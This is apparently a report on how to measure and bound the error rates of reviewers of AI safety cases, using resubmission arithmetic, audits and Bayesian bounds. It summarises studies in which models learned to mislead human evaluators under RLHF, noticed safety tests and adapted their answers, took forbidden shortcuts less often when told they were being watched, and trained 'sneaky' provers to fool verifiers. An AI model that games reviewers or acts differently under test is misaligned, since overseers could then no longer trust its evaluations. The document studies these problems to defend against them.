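A catch rate measured in a test describes how one reviewer handled one set of cases on one occasion. Outside the test, authors revise rejected cases and resubmit them, and reviewers may read a real case differently from a test case. Either can make the measured rates wrong for real use.

### Submitting until the case passes

Suppose a reviewer catches 95 per cent of flawed cases, so a flawed case has a 5 per cent chance of passing on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails 20 times in a row is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. It therefore has a 64 per cent chance of passing within 20 attempts, even though the reviewer is equally strict each time.

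Extra attempts also help sound cases. Within *k* attempts, the reviewer accepts a share 1 − *r*^*k* of flawed cases and 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k* of sound ones. The table assumes that half of the cases are flawed, that the reviewer accepts 90 per cent of sound cases at each attempt (*s* = 0.9), and that authors never repair a flaw.

| Attempts allowed | Flawed cases accepted | Sound cases accepted | Risk after acceptance |
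|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 90% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 14% | 99.9% | 12% |
| 5 | 23% | almost 100% | 18% |
| 20 | 64% | almost 100% | 39% |

A second attempt already brings the share of sound cases accepted to 99 per cent. Further attempts let in almost nothing but flawed cases.

The attempts may not be independent. If the reviewer can never recognise the flaws in 5 per cent of flawed cases and always catches the rest, 20 attempts let through the same 5 per cent as one attempt. Mahmud's AI reviewers were close to this, as they usually repeated their verdicts on chip designs. Reviews of long documents seem to vary more. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) had four open models review 984 conference submissions three times each, and the three scores were not all the same for 40.5 per cent of papers. The share of flawed cases that pass within 20 attempts is therefore between 5 and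 64 per cent, provided that revising a flawed case doesn't make it easier to pass.

A flawed safety case will often become more likely to pass with each attempt as its authors adapt. If the chance of passing starts at 5 per cent and rises by five percentage points with each attempt, 56 per cent of flawed cases pass within five attempts, compared with 23 per cent if the chance stays at 5 per cent.

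### What feedback repairs and what it leaves

Reviewers usually explain a rejection, and the explanation can help the author improve the case or only make it more likely to be accepted. Suppose 100 cases each contain a fatal flaw that the reviewer recognises, and 20 of them also contain one that the reviewer cannot recognise. The reviewer rejects all 100 and explains why. If every author then repairs the named flaw, the reviewer accepts all 100. The feedback has made 80 of them sound, but the reviewer's catch rate has fallen from 100 per cent on the first drafts to zero on the 20 cases that are still flawed.

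Now suppose that 40 of the authors only reword the passage, and this satisfies the reviewer. Those 40 cases are still flawed, as are 12 of the 60 repaired ones, so 52 of the 100 accepted cases are flawed. Whether an author repairs the case or only rewords the passage, the reviewer sees that the objection no longer applies.

Hatzel and colleagues tested how much rewording alone can raise a paper's review score. One model, Qwen3.6-35B, reviewed each paper and edited it in response, for up to ten rounds, under instructions to make only superficial changes. The score rose for 36 per cent of papers and fell for 22 per cent. Much of this was chance, since repeated reviews of the unedited papers gave a higher score for 27 per cent and a lower one for 28 per cent. The remaining effect was small, but largest for papers that the conference had rejected, where 42 per cent of scores rose and 19 per cent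 fell. Some edits restructured the text and may have made it better. Hatzel and colleagues did not check whether the edits would also raise scores from human reviewers or other models.

*AppliedScientist* (2026) did use another reviewer. It describes a system that revised 30 papers in response to an AI reviewer's comments. That reviewer's average score rose from 5.4 for the originals to 6.5 for the best version of each paper. Choosing the best version by the same reviewer's scores exaggerates the gain, because some scores are high by luck. But a second AI reviewer, whose comments the system never received, also scored later versions higher, and the paper concludes that the improvement was genuine. The two reviewers might instead favour the same style, but the check is still worth copying. If only the reviewer who gave the feedback scores later versions higher, the author has probably learned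 to satisfy that reviewer.

### Authors trained on approval

An AI author can adapt to reviewers before it submits anything, because its developers may have trained it on people's approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to imitate human ratings and then scores the language model's outputs during training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes wrong outputs harder to catch.

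They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They tried two reward models for the stories, and for the programs they used an automatic reward that imitated the simple checks people tend to run. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew whether what they were judging came from before or after training.

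| Task | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for the task | 41% | 65% |
| Stories, general reward model | 47% | 70% |
| Programs | 30% | 48% |

The students' catch rate for wrong programs fell from 70 to 52 per cent, though they spent slightly longer on each program. The models hardly got better at the tasks. After training, their wrong programs contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for, and their arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. A catch rate measured before training would have been far too high an estimate for the same evaluators afterwards.

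Wen and colleagues also tried an automatic detector that reads a model's internal activity. It almost perfectly identified the flawed programs of a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on the flawed programs from Wen's experiment.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later re-examination by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts doubt on the size of these effects. They found that the training code cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the right answer in about 87 per cent of examples. The reward model was not given the stories at all. After they corrected this for the general reward model and switched to a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the programming experiment. In a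 reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original team defended the set-up as realistic, arguing that many developers shorten inputs and real evaluators lack the time to check long sources.

The corrected result makes the 2024 figures weak evidence about ordinary training. They are better evidence about settings where the author cannot produce a right answer and the grader cannot check the sources. Safety review could become such a setting if Westover is right that developers cannot write sound cases for dangerously capable models, and if reviewers see only redacted evidence. Giving reviewers the underlying evidence is therefore a defence against persuasive authors. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) similarly finds that an AI judge's blind spots depend more on how the judge is connected to the task than on which model is the judge.

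More recent experiments give a better idea of what authors learn from a reviewer's mistakes. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used AI judges' verdicts to train small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". When a judge wrongly rewarded an answer, the model mostly memorised it for that one question. On training questions, judges rewarded wrong answers from the models they had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points.

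Consistent biases spread much further. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. The model then declined to answer 98 per cent of new questions of this kind that it had previously got right. The problem was not visible in its overall accuracy or its rate of "I don't know". A majority vote of five judges caused nearly the same loss.

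An author model trained on a safety reviewer's verdicts would probably also learn the reviewer's consistent preferences, but not its random errors. If the reviewer always rejects one kind of sound argument, authors will stop using it, and the share of sound cases accepted will rise even though the reviewer has not improved. The verdicts also give authors no reason to remove a class of flaw that the reviewer always misses.

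### Training authors to be easy to check

Prover–verifier training tries to make the author's adaptation useful. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied it at OpenAI to school mathematics problems with known answers. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a smaller one, the verifier, judges them. Each round has two steps:

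1. The verifier learns to tell correct from incorrect solutions, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns a reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role it earns a reward for solutions that are incorrect and convince the verifier.

The verifier is meant to accept the helpful prover's correct solutions and reject every incorrect one, even from a prover trained to fool it. Accepting correct solutions corresponds to high specificity. Rejecting incorrect ones corresponds to a high catch rate, but rejecting every one is a stricter standard than a high average over planted flaws because it covers the worst case.

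Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also became better at judging the helpful solutions, although only the small model had judged solutions during training. They became worse at judging the sneaky ones, whose errors grew subtler. A prover trained only to get the right answer was highly accurate, but people found its solutions hard to check. The helpful prover was less accurate, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

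*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) keeps the original solver unchanged and trains a second model to translate its solutions into a form that is easier to check. The solutions became easier to follow without any loss of accuracy, but the paper leaves a human study to later work.

The main obstacle to using this training for safety cases is that it requires knowing which solutions are correct, and nobody can label thousands of safety cases that way. The results also apply only to the attacks that Kirchner and colleagues tried. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes a limit on wrong acceptances that holds for every possible prover from an average over a set of tasks, and an experiment with a few trained provers cannot establish such a limit. Still, a sneaky prover could supply planted flaws that get harder to catch as the reviewer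 improves, though the testers would have to keep it away from authors.

### Reviewers who rarely meet a flaw

People often miss things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists replications of this low-prevalence effect with letters, road hazards, baggage X-rays, mammograms and pictures of skin lesions. Training does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security officers.

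Planted-flaw tests often contain a far higher proportion of flawed cases than real work does. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40 per cent or more of targets that appear in at most a tenth of images. Suppose a safety reviewer misses 5 per cent of flawed cases in a test but 40 per cent in use, where a tenth of submissions are flawed. If the reviewer accepts 90 per cent of sound cases, 4.7 per cent of accepted cases will be flawed, about eight times the 0.6 per cent expected from the test's miss rate.

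That example may exaggerate the problem for safety cases. Visual searches take seconds, while a good review takes weeks, and none of these experiments shows whether the effect extends to long arguments. Also, far more than one in ten frontier AI safety cases may be flawed. If reviewers come to expect flaws, the greater danger may be that they reject sound cases.

AI reviewers may not share people's tendency to miss rare flaws, or may miss them for different reasons. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to drifting attention. An AI model that reviews each case in a new session has no memory of earlier cases, so it cannot learn from them that flaws are rare. Its instructions or training could still lead it to expect few flaws.

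Real weapons are rare in passengers' bags, so airports add fake ones to the X-ray images that security officers check. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes systems that project recorded X-ray images of guns, bombs and knives onto images of passengers' bags. Many countries require this practice, which is meant to improve detection, and airports also use the results to identify officers who miss too many threats. Missing a projected threat endangers nobody, because it exists only on the screen. But some of the images look unrealistic, and an officer who spots them for that reason will score better than they would on real weapons.

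Adding artificial targets is a more reliable way to measure detection than to improve it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and only one increased detection of rare targets. That remedy added short bursts in which targets were common and searchers received feedback, but it also caused more false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan.

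### AI reviewers that recognise the test

An AI reviewer that recognizes a case as a test may behave differently and give the answers that evaluators expect. OpenAI said in December 2026 that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). OpenAI has also reported that o3 and newer models reasoned more about their situation as reinforcement learning went on, even though the training was meant to improve their capabilities.

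Suppose an AI reviewer recognises 80 per cent of planted-flaw cases as tests, and catches 98 per cent of the flaws in those cases but only 70 per cent in cases it takes to be real. Its catch rate is 92 per cent in the test and 70 per cent in use. If half of submissions are flawed and specificity is 90 per cent, the risk that an accepted case is flawed is 25 per cent, compared with 8 per cent if calculated from the test's catch rate.

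Catch rates on planted flaws can also understate how well a reviewer does in real work. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but they did much better when told what the test measured and much worse when told a false purpose for it. An AI reviewer that mistakes a planted-flaw test for a test of tact or speed might therefore miss flaws that it would catch in real work.

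A model's beliefs about its grader can strongly affect its behaviour. *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, describes an experiment by OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research. The researchers trained copies of a model on documents that made opposite claims about what its grader rewarded. A version of o3 from late in training then broke a promise in 87 per cent of runs when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and in 9 per cent when they said it rewarded honesty. In each case, the documents also said that the company's leaders wanted the opposite.

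A new version of a model can react differently from its predecessor to being told about a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which it calls very tentative, that gave two Anthropic models a task with a forbidden shortcut. Adding a sentence that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's use of the shortcut from 34 to 7 per cent of runs, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The sentence revealed what the benchmark measured, which may be why it had an effect when Hsu and Arnesen's bare announcement did not.

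These experiments tested models that carry out tasks rather than models that review documents. They show that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour, but they do not measure how much it would change a catch rate on safety cases.

### Testing within real work

The best protection against both problems is to plant flaws in the cases that reviewers handle every day, without announcing which ones. A company could do this as follows:

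1. A small team outside the review copies a real submission, plants one fatal flaw in the copy and records it in a confidential register.
2. The reviewer receives the copy in place of the original, with the usual files, tools and deadline.
3. After the reviewer gives a verdict, the team withdraws the copy before anyone can act on it.
4. A different reviewer assesses the original from the beginning, and only that verdict counts.

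Replacing a real case with an altered copy is better than adding an invented case, because reviewers in a company with few cases would notice an extra one. The supporting files must agree with the altered text, since AIAIAI.FYI warns that inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal a test to a model. In a process like OpenAI's, the person who writes the dissent report could receive the altered copy, but the leaders with a veto should see only the original. Reviewers should know that the company plants flaws, but not when it does so.

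The planted flaws should be rare enough that flawed cases do not become much more common than usual. This makes the test slow, because a team that alters one submission in 20 needs 1,200 submissions to plant 60 flaws. A frontier AI developer might plant only ten flaws in total, and even if the reviewer caught them all, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the catch rate would run from 69 to 100 per cent. Ten flaws can still expose a reviewer who does well only in announced tests.

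With an AI reviewer, the tester can also run the same altered cases with and without telling it that they are part of a flaw-detection test. If the catch rate is much higher when the reviewer is told, the rate from announced tests is higher than should be expected in real work. It also helps to check the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

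Because authors may resubmit a case until it passes, the company should log every submission, including withdrawn drafts and cases that return under a new name. Without the log, a case that passed on its twentieth attempt looks the same as one that passed on its first. The log will be incomplete if the reviewer is a publicly available model, because authors can test drafts on it before submitting. The final decision should therefore depend on a reviewer whom authors cannot consult and whose comments they have not seen. Reference reviews of some accepted cases would provide a further check.

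A limit of two or three attempts blocks few sound cases if the reviewer rarely rejects them. At a specificity of 40 per cent, though, 22 per cent of sound cases would fail three times in a row. A case that reaches the limit should therefore go to a reference review instead of being dropped. Each resubmission also needs a full review, preferably by someone who has not seen the earlier version.

All of these measurements go out of date. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models. A company should repeat the test whenever it changes the reviewing model or its instructions, and whenever authors start using a new model to write their cases, since the reviewer may catch fewer of the flaws that the new model leaves.

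## Deciding what measurements justify trusting an acceptance

Someone who has to rely on accepted safety cases can decide whether to trust them in four steps:

1. **Set a limit.** Work out the highest tolerable risk after acceptance from the harm at stake.
2. **Choose the evidence.** The decision-maker can combine separate measurements of the reviewer and the submissions, give reference reviews to a random sample of accepted cases, or have machines check part of the argument. These approaches also work together.
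3. **Compute a pessimistic bound.** Find the highest risk that fits the evidence and compare it with the limit.
4. **State when the result expires.** List the changes that would make the measurements out of date.

The limit should come first, because someone who has already seen the bound will be tempted to call it tolerable.

### From the harm at stake to a tolerable risk

A small doubt about a safety claim can matter more than the claim itself. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, express this in a formula. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true, *q*₁ the highest probability of an accident if it is true, and *q*₂ the highest probability if it is false. Then:

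probability of an accident ≤ *p* × *q*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *q*₂

Suppose a manufacturer claims the chance of a catastrophic failure is at most one in a billion per flight. An assessor is 99 per cent sure of this, but thinks the chance could be one in a thousand if the claim is wrong. The formula gives about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed figure. Nearly all of that figure comes from the 1 per cent doubt, so claiming one in a trillion instead would barely change the result.

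The same reasoning gives a limit for the risk after acceptance:

tolerable risk = (tolerable chance of harm − chance if the case is sound) / (chance if the case is flawed − chance if the case is sound)

Suppose a year of using an AI model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of severe harm if its safety case is sound and up to 1 in 100 if the case is flawed. If the decision-maker can tolerate a 1 in 1,000 chance, the probability that an accepted case is flawed can be at most 9 per cent. If the chance of severe harm with a flawed case could be as high as 1 in 10, that limit falls to 0.9 per cent. If the risk is more than the decision-maker can tolerate even with a sound case, no review can justify using the model.

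The chance of harm when a safety case is flawed is hard to estimate. Bishop and colleagues suggest that companies and regulators study how often past safety claims were wrong, and how badly. Frontier AI has little such history, so a cautious decision-maker has to assume the chance is high and accept a strict limit.

### Combining separate measurements

The first kind of evidence consists of the four quantities in the basic formula and its extension to unlisted flaws: the catch rate on known classes, the share of flaws in other classes, the specificity and the base rate. The risk rises when the catch rate or the specificity falls, and when the share of flaws in other classes or the base rate rises. Given bounds on these quantities, we can therefore calculate the highest possible risk by setting each one to its worst value.

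Suppose the measurements support these bounds:

- The reviewer catches at least 86 per cent of cases with flaws of known classes. This is the lower end of the confidence interval for a reviewer who caught 57 out of 60.
- At most 15 per cent of natural flaws belong to classes that the test left out, and the reviewer may miss them all.
- The reviewer accepts at least 80 per cent of sound cases.
- At most half of the submissions are flawed.

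The overall catch rate could then be as low as 0.85 × 0.86, or 73 per cent. Of 500 flawed cases, the reviewer would accept about 134, along with 400 of 500 sound ones, so 25 per cent of the accepted cases would be flawed. The table starts from optimistic figures and adds one pessimistic bound at a time.

| Assumption | Risk after acceptance |
|---|---|
| Catch rate 95%, no unlisted classes, specificity 90%, base rate 50% | 5% |
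| Catch rate only 86% | 13% |
| Also, 15% of flaws in unlisted classes, all missed | 23% |
| Also, specificity only 80% | 25% |
| Also, base rate 90% | 75% |

Someone with a limit of 9 per cent should not rely on this reviewer's acceptances, even though the headline figures seemed to meet that limit comfortably. The table indicates that a better estimate of the specificity could remove only two percentage points. The decision-maker first needs some evidence that the base rate is not 90 per cent. The planted-flaw test cannot supply that evidence, because the tester chose how many flawed cases to include. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* gives the same warning about medical studies that recruit sick and healthy people separately, and adds that such studies tend to pick people whose condition is unusually clear-cut.

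The 25 per cent is not a 95 per cent bound, even if each of the four inputs is. Each input then has up to a 5 per cent chance of being wrong in the dangerous direction, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 20 per cent. That leaves only 80 per cent confidence in the combined figure. To get 95 per cent, the tester can divide the permitted 5 per cent error among the four inputs and calculate each bound at 98.75 per cent confidence. This costs little for the catch rate, where the bound falls from 86 to 85 per cent. (The 86 per cent was already a 97.5 per cent bound, because a 95 per cent interval can be wrong at either end.)

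Multiplying the four confidence levels gives 81 per cent, but that figure is valid only if the errors are independent, and they may not be. For example, if the planted flaws were too easy to catch, the measured catch rate is too high, and so is any estimate of the base rate that relies on it.

Some of the inputs may not be bounds. The 15 per cent for unlisted classes was the Good–Turing estimate from 40 past flaws, and its confidence interval reached 31 per cent. Using 31 per cent instead raises the risk at a base rate of 50 per cent from 25 to 34 per cent.

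It is also easy to choose a value that seems pessimistic but understates the risk that an accepted case is flawed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, warns that an assumption can be conservative for one question and optimistic for another. For example, a low specificity raises the risk in the basic formula. But suppose the tester estimates the base rate from the reviewer's rejections, with 40 per cent of cases rejected and a catch rate of 95 per cent. Lowering the specificity from 90 to 80 per cent then reduces the risk from 2.9 to 2.2 per cent, because more of the rejections must have been mistakes and fewer of the submissions flawed. The tester therefore has to try the whole range of values in the full calculation.

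### Auditing accepted cases at random

A more direct approach is to select accepted cases at random and give each a reference review. The share found to be flawed estimates the risk that an accepted case is flawed. This method does not require knowing the base rate, the specificity, or whether planted flaws resemble natural ones. It also counts flaws of unlisted classes, if the reference reviewers recognise them.

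If the reference reviewers find no fatal flaw in 30 accepted cases, the risk after acceptance is at most 9.5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If they find one flawed case, the bound is 15 per cent.

Reference reviewers miss flaws too. If they recognise only 70 per cent of flawed cases, the 9.5 per cent bound covers only the flawed cases they would recognise, and the bound on all flawed cases is 9.5/0.7, or 14 per cent. To get below the 9 per cent limit, they would have to examine 32 cases without finding a flaw if their reviews were perfect, and 47 if they recognised 70 per cent of flawed cases. The correction requires an estimate of this recognition rate, which a tester could get by planting flaws in a few of the cases the reference reviewers see, or by having a second team repeat some of the reviews.

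Cases that reviewers cannot decide, or that developers withhold, can be counted as flawed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) takes a similar worst-case approach to driving records that leave it unclear which kinds of failure occurred. It calculates the result for every possible version of the record and keeps the worst. If the reference reviewers cannot decide whether two of the 30 cases are flawed, counting both as flawed raises the bound from 9.5 to about 20 per cent. If a developer refuses to open five of the 30 to the auditors, counting those five as flawed raises it to 32 per cent. Counting withheld cases this way may be harsh on a developer with a good reason for secrecy, but leaving them out would let developers remove their worst cases from the sample.

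The audit's reliability also depends on the evidence the auditors see. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on information from the company. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by it, but Brundage and colleagues judge that the top two levels are not yet feasible. Trusting a clean audit today therefore means assuming that the developer's evidence is genuine.

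Someone other than the developer should draw the sample. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, leaves companies to design and disclose their own safety practices and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. These bodies could draw the sample, though the report says that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

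### Why suspicion is a bad way to choose cases

Companies usually look harder at cases that someone has rejected or doubts. This is a sensible way to find flaws, but it biases measurements of the reviewer's accuracy. Medical researchers call this verification bias, and Begg and Greenes published a correction for it in 1983.

Cronin and Vickers (2008) explain the problem with an invented example in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Doctors scan 500 people for cancer, and the scan looks abnormal in 100. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 people with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5.

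Counting only people with a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91 per cent. But the doctors examined three quarters of the people with abnormal scans and only a tenth of the others. The correction scales up each group:

1. Two thirds of the biopsies after an abnormal scan found cancer, so about 67 of all 100 people with abnormal scans have it.
2. One eighth of the biopsies after a normal scan found cancer, so about 50 of all 400 people with normal scans have it.
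3. The scan therefore caught 67 of 117 cancers, or 57 per cent.

Specificity changes in the opposite direction, from 58 to 91 per cent. A company that gave reference reviews to most of its rejected safety cases but few of its accepted ones would make the same mistakes. If it examined only rejected cases, it would never find a flawed case that the reviewer had accepted, so the reviewer's catch rate would appear to be 100 per cent.

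The mistake is common. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review in which 54 per cent of 112 studies from major medical journals had verification bias.

The correction is unreliable when the reference check finds few misses. In the cancer example, finding one cancer instead of two after a normal scan would raise the corrected catch rate from 77 to 87 per cent. Cronin and Vickers also discuss a real study that reported a corrected catch rate of 100 per cent for a cervical cancer test. One missed cancer among the women who had the reference examination would have lowered that rate to 70 per cent.

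The risk after acceptance is easier to estimate than the catch rate because it concerns only accepted cases. In the example, 5 of the 40 people examined after a normal scan had cancer, or 12.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4 to 27 per cent. Doctors examined a larger share of the people with abnormal scans, but that doesn't affect this estimate. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* confirms that such estimates are unbiased if the choice of whom to examine depends only on the test result, and biased if it also depends on other information about the patient. Auditors of safety cases must therefore choose at random among the accepted ones. Picking cases that look weak would overstate the risk, and letting developers volunteer their best ones would understate it.

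Auditors can also examine suspicious cases if they keep the results out of the estimate. They should not apply a weaker standard to the cases they leave out. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal results received the reference test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of later signs of a clot. The equivalent for safety cases would be to count an accepted case as sound because the system has had no accident, although a system can be harmless for reasons its safety case never established.

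### Having machines check part of the argument

A reviewer's error rates matter less when less of the safety case depends on the reviewer's judgement. A program can recalculate every number from the raw test results, check that each claim cites evidence and each listed hazard has a countermeasure, and confirm that the main claim follows logically from the supporting claims. Engineers can sometimes also prove that software meets its specification.

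How much a machine check lowers the risk that an accepted case is flawed depends on which flaws it can check. Suppose half of submissions are flawed, and the reviewer accepts 90 per cent of sound cases. In 40 per cent of the flawed cases, a machine can check the fatal flaw. The reviewer catches 95 per cent of those flaws and 60 per cent of the rest. Then 22 per cent of accepted cases are flawed. Adding a perfect machine check lowers this only to 21 per cent, because the reviewer was already catching nearly all of the flaws that the machine finds.

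The checks can reduce the risk more if developers run them before submission and repair what they find. Fewer flawed cases then reach the reviewer, and the risk falls to 16 per cent. If reviewers instead use the time they save to raise their catch rate on the remaining flaws from 60 to 75 per cent, the risk falls to 14 per cent. Without one of these changes, the risk stays almost the same, even though a developer could truthfully say that a machine had checked much of the case.

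Many things stay unchecked:

- whether the formal statements mean what the written case says
- whether the specification describes safe behaviour
- whether the list of hazards is complete
- whether the tests resemble real use
- whether the evidence is genuine and concerns the system in use

A program could confirm, for example, that the conclusion of Google DeepMind's argument about scheming follows from its premises, but the outside reviewers' doubts were about the premises.

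In *Design for Validation*, a NASA paper on life-critical computers, Johnson and Butler argue that formal verification is practical only if engineers design the system for it. Nobody designs large language models that way. Formal verification is more promising for the software around a model, such as the code that isolates a training environment or decides which commands the model may run. A proof about that code could replace a reviewer's judgement on one part of the safety case, as long as someone checks that the proof covers the escape routes that matter.

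### Combining two arguments for one claim

A developer who cannot make one argument strong enough may add a second, and a decision-maker may likewise want both a planted-flaw test and an audit. Multiplying the doubts that remain after each argument may not be valid. If each leaves a 12 per cent chance that the claim is false, multiplying would give 1.4 per cent for the two together.

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) examines this reasoning with a mathematical model. In the model, two arguments support the claim that a safety system fails at most once in 1,000 demands. One relies on 4,602 tests without a failure, and the other on a proof that the system meets its specification. Either argument can mislead, because the procedure that judges the test results (the oracle) may overlook failures and the specification may be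 wrong.

In one example, each argument alone leaves a 12 per cent doubt and the two together leave 4.5 per cent. The second argument is well worth having, but the remaining doubt is about three times the 1.4 per cent you would get by multiplying the two doubts.

The result depends heavily on whether the two arguments fail together. In another example, the assessor is 80 per cent sure that the specification is correct. The remaining doubt is 0.02 per cent if the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, but 9.8 per cent if the oracle is always wrong in those cases.

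Adding a second argument can even reduce confidence. Littlewood and Wright found values for which the tests alone gave 99.96 per cent confidence in the claim, and adding a successful proof lowered it to 96.7 per cent. With these values, a system would rarely pass the proof against a correct specification but would always pass against a wrong one. Passing therefore suggests that the specification may be wrong, and raises doubt about it from 0.04 to 3.7 per cent. Littlewood and Wright concede that some of the values seem unrealistic and that the assumption about wrong specifications is deliberately pessimistic. The example is still a reason to ask what else could explain a favourable result.

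A developer might argue that an AI model is safe because it failed tests of dangerous abilities, and because monitoring would stop it anyway. If the model can recognise tests and hide what it can do, both arguments may fail, because the developer probably tested the monitoring on the same model. Similarly, if the same team runs a planted-flaw test and a random audit of the reviewer from the same list of hazards, the two provide much less evidence than independent checks would.

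### Evidence from a handful of cases

Frontier AI developers have written few safety cases, which limits all of these methods. Suppose a company has accepted 12 cases, and auditors examine six at random and find no flaw. They can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that at most three of the 12 are flawed, and any flawed cases would be among the six they did not examine. If the auditors examine all 12 and find them sound, the company can trust those 12 as far as it trusts the auditors, but the 95 per cent upper bound on the risk that a future accepted case is flawed is still 22 per cent.

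More testing solves this problem only up to a point. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software that should fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until its first failure would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. Safety cases don't need such extreme figures, but the arithmetic is similar. Showing that the risk after acceptance is below 1 per cent would require 299 audits that all find no flaw. At about four person-months each, those audits would take about 100 person-years.

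Butler and Finelli also reject the popular shortcut of combining several separately written programs and multiplying their failure probabilities. This assumes that the programs fail independently, which no feasible experiment could establish at such low failure rates. The same objection applies to using two reviewers who each miss 5 per cent of flaws. If their misses were independent, both would miss 0.25 per cent of flaws, but confirming that rate directly would take about 1,200 planted flaws without a joint miss.

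Prior evidence can make up for some of the missing cases. In Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a prior, which describes how probable each possible failure rate is, and updates it as results come in. A prior chosen for mathematical convenience may contain beliefs that nobody can justify. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) helped to found conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then works out the worst conclusion compatible with those beliefs and the test results.

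The number of tests needed to trust a program can depend heavily on the assessor's prior assumptions. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how many tests without a failure would make an assessor 99 per cent sure that a program will handle its next 46 tasks. An assessor who uses a standard prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely needs 4,602 tests. One who keeps only a few features of that prior and assumes the worst about the rest needs between 39,000 and 47,000.

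The same method works for audits. Suppose a decision-maker is 80 per cent sure, from separate measurements of the reviewer, that the risk after acceptance is at most 5 per cent, and has no idea how high it might be otherwise. Before any audit, the worst-case chance that the next accepted case is flawed is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 100%, or 24 per cent. It drops to 6.5 per cent after five perfect reference reviews find no flaw, and to 5.6 per cent after 12. The first few reviews lower it most because they would almost certainly have exposed a reviewer whose acceptances were mostly flawed. It can never fall below 5 per cent, because the decision-maker never claimed the risk was lower than that.

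These figures are average probabilities, not 95 per cent bounds, and they depend on the decision-maker's initial belief. If the decision-maker starts only 50 per cent sure, the worst case after 12 clean audits is 7.1 per cent.

If the auditors find even one flawed case, the good result is lost and the worst-case chance rises to 100 per cent. This happens because "at most 5 per cent" includes zero. One flaw rules out zero, and on the most pessimistic reading, nearly all the reviewer's acceptances are then flawed. Salako and Muhammad note the same effect in software and argue that it is not overly cautious, because it reflects how little the assessor was willing to claim. Avoiding it requires evidence for a more detailed belief, for instance that the risk is probably between 1 and 5 per cent and very unlikely to exceed 20 per cent.

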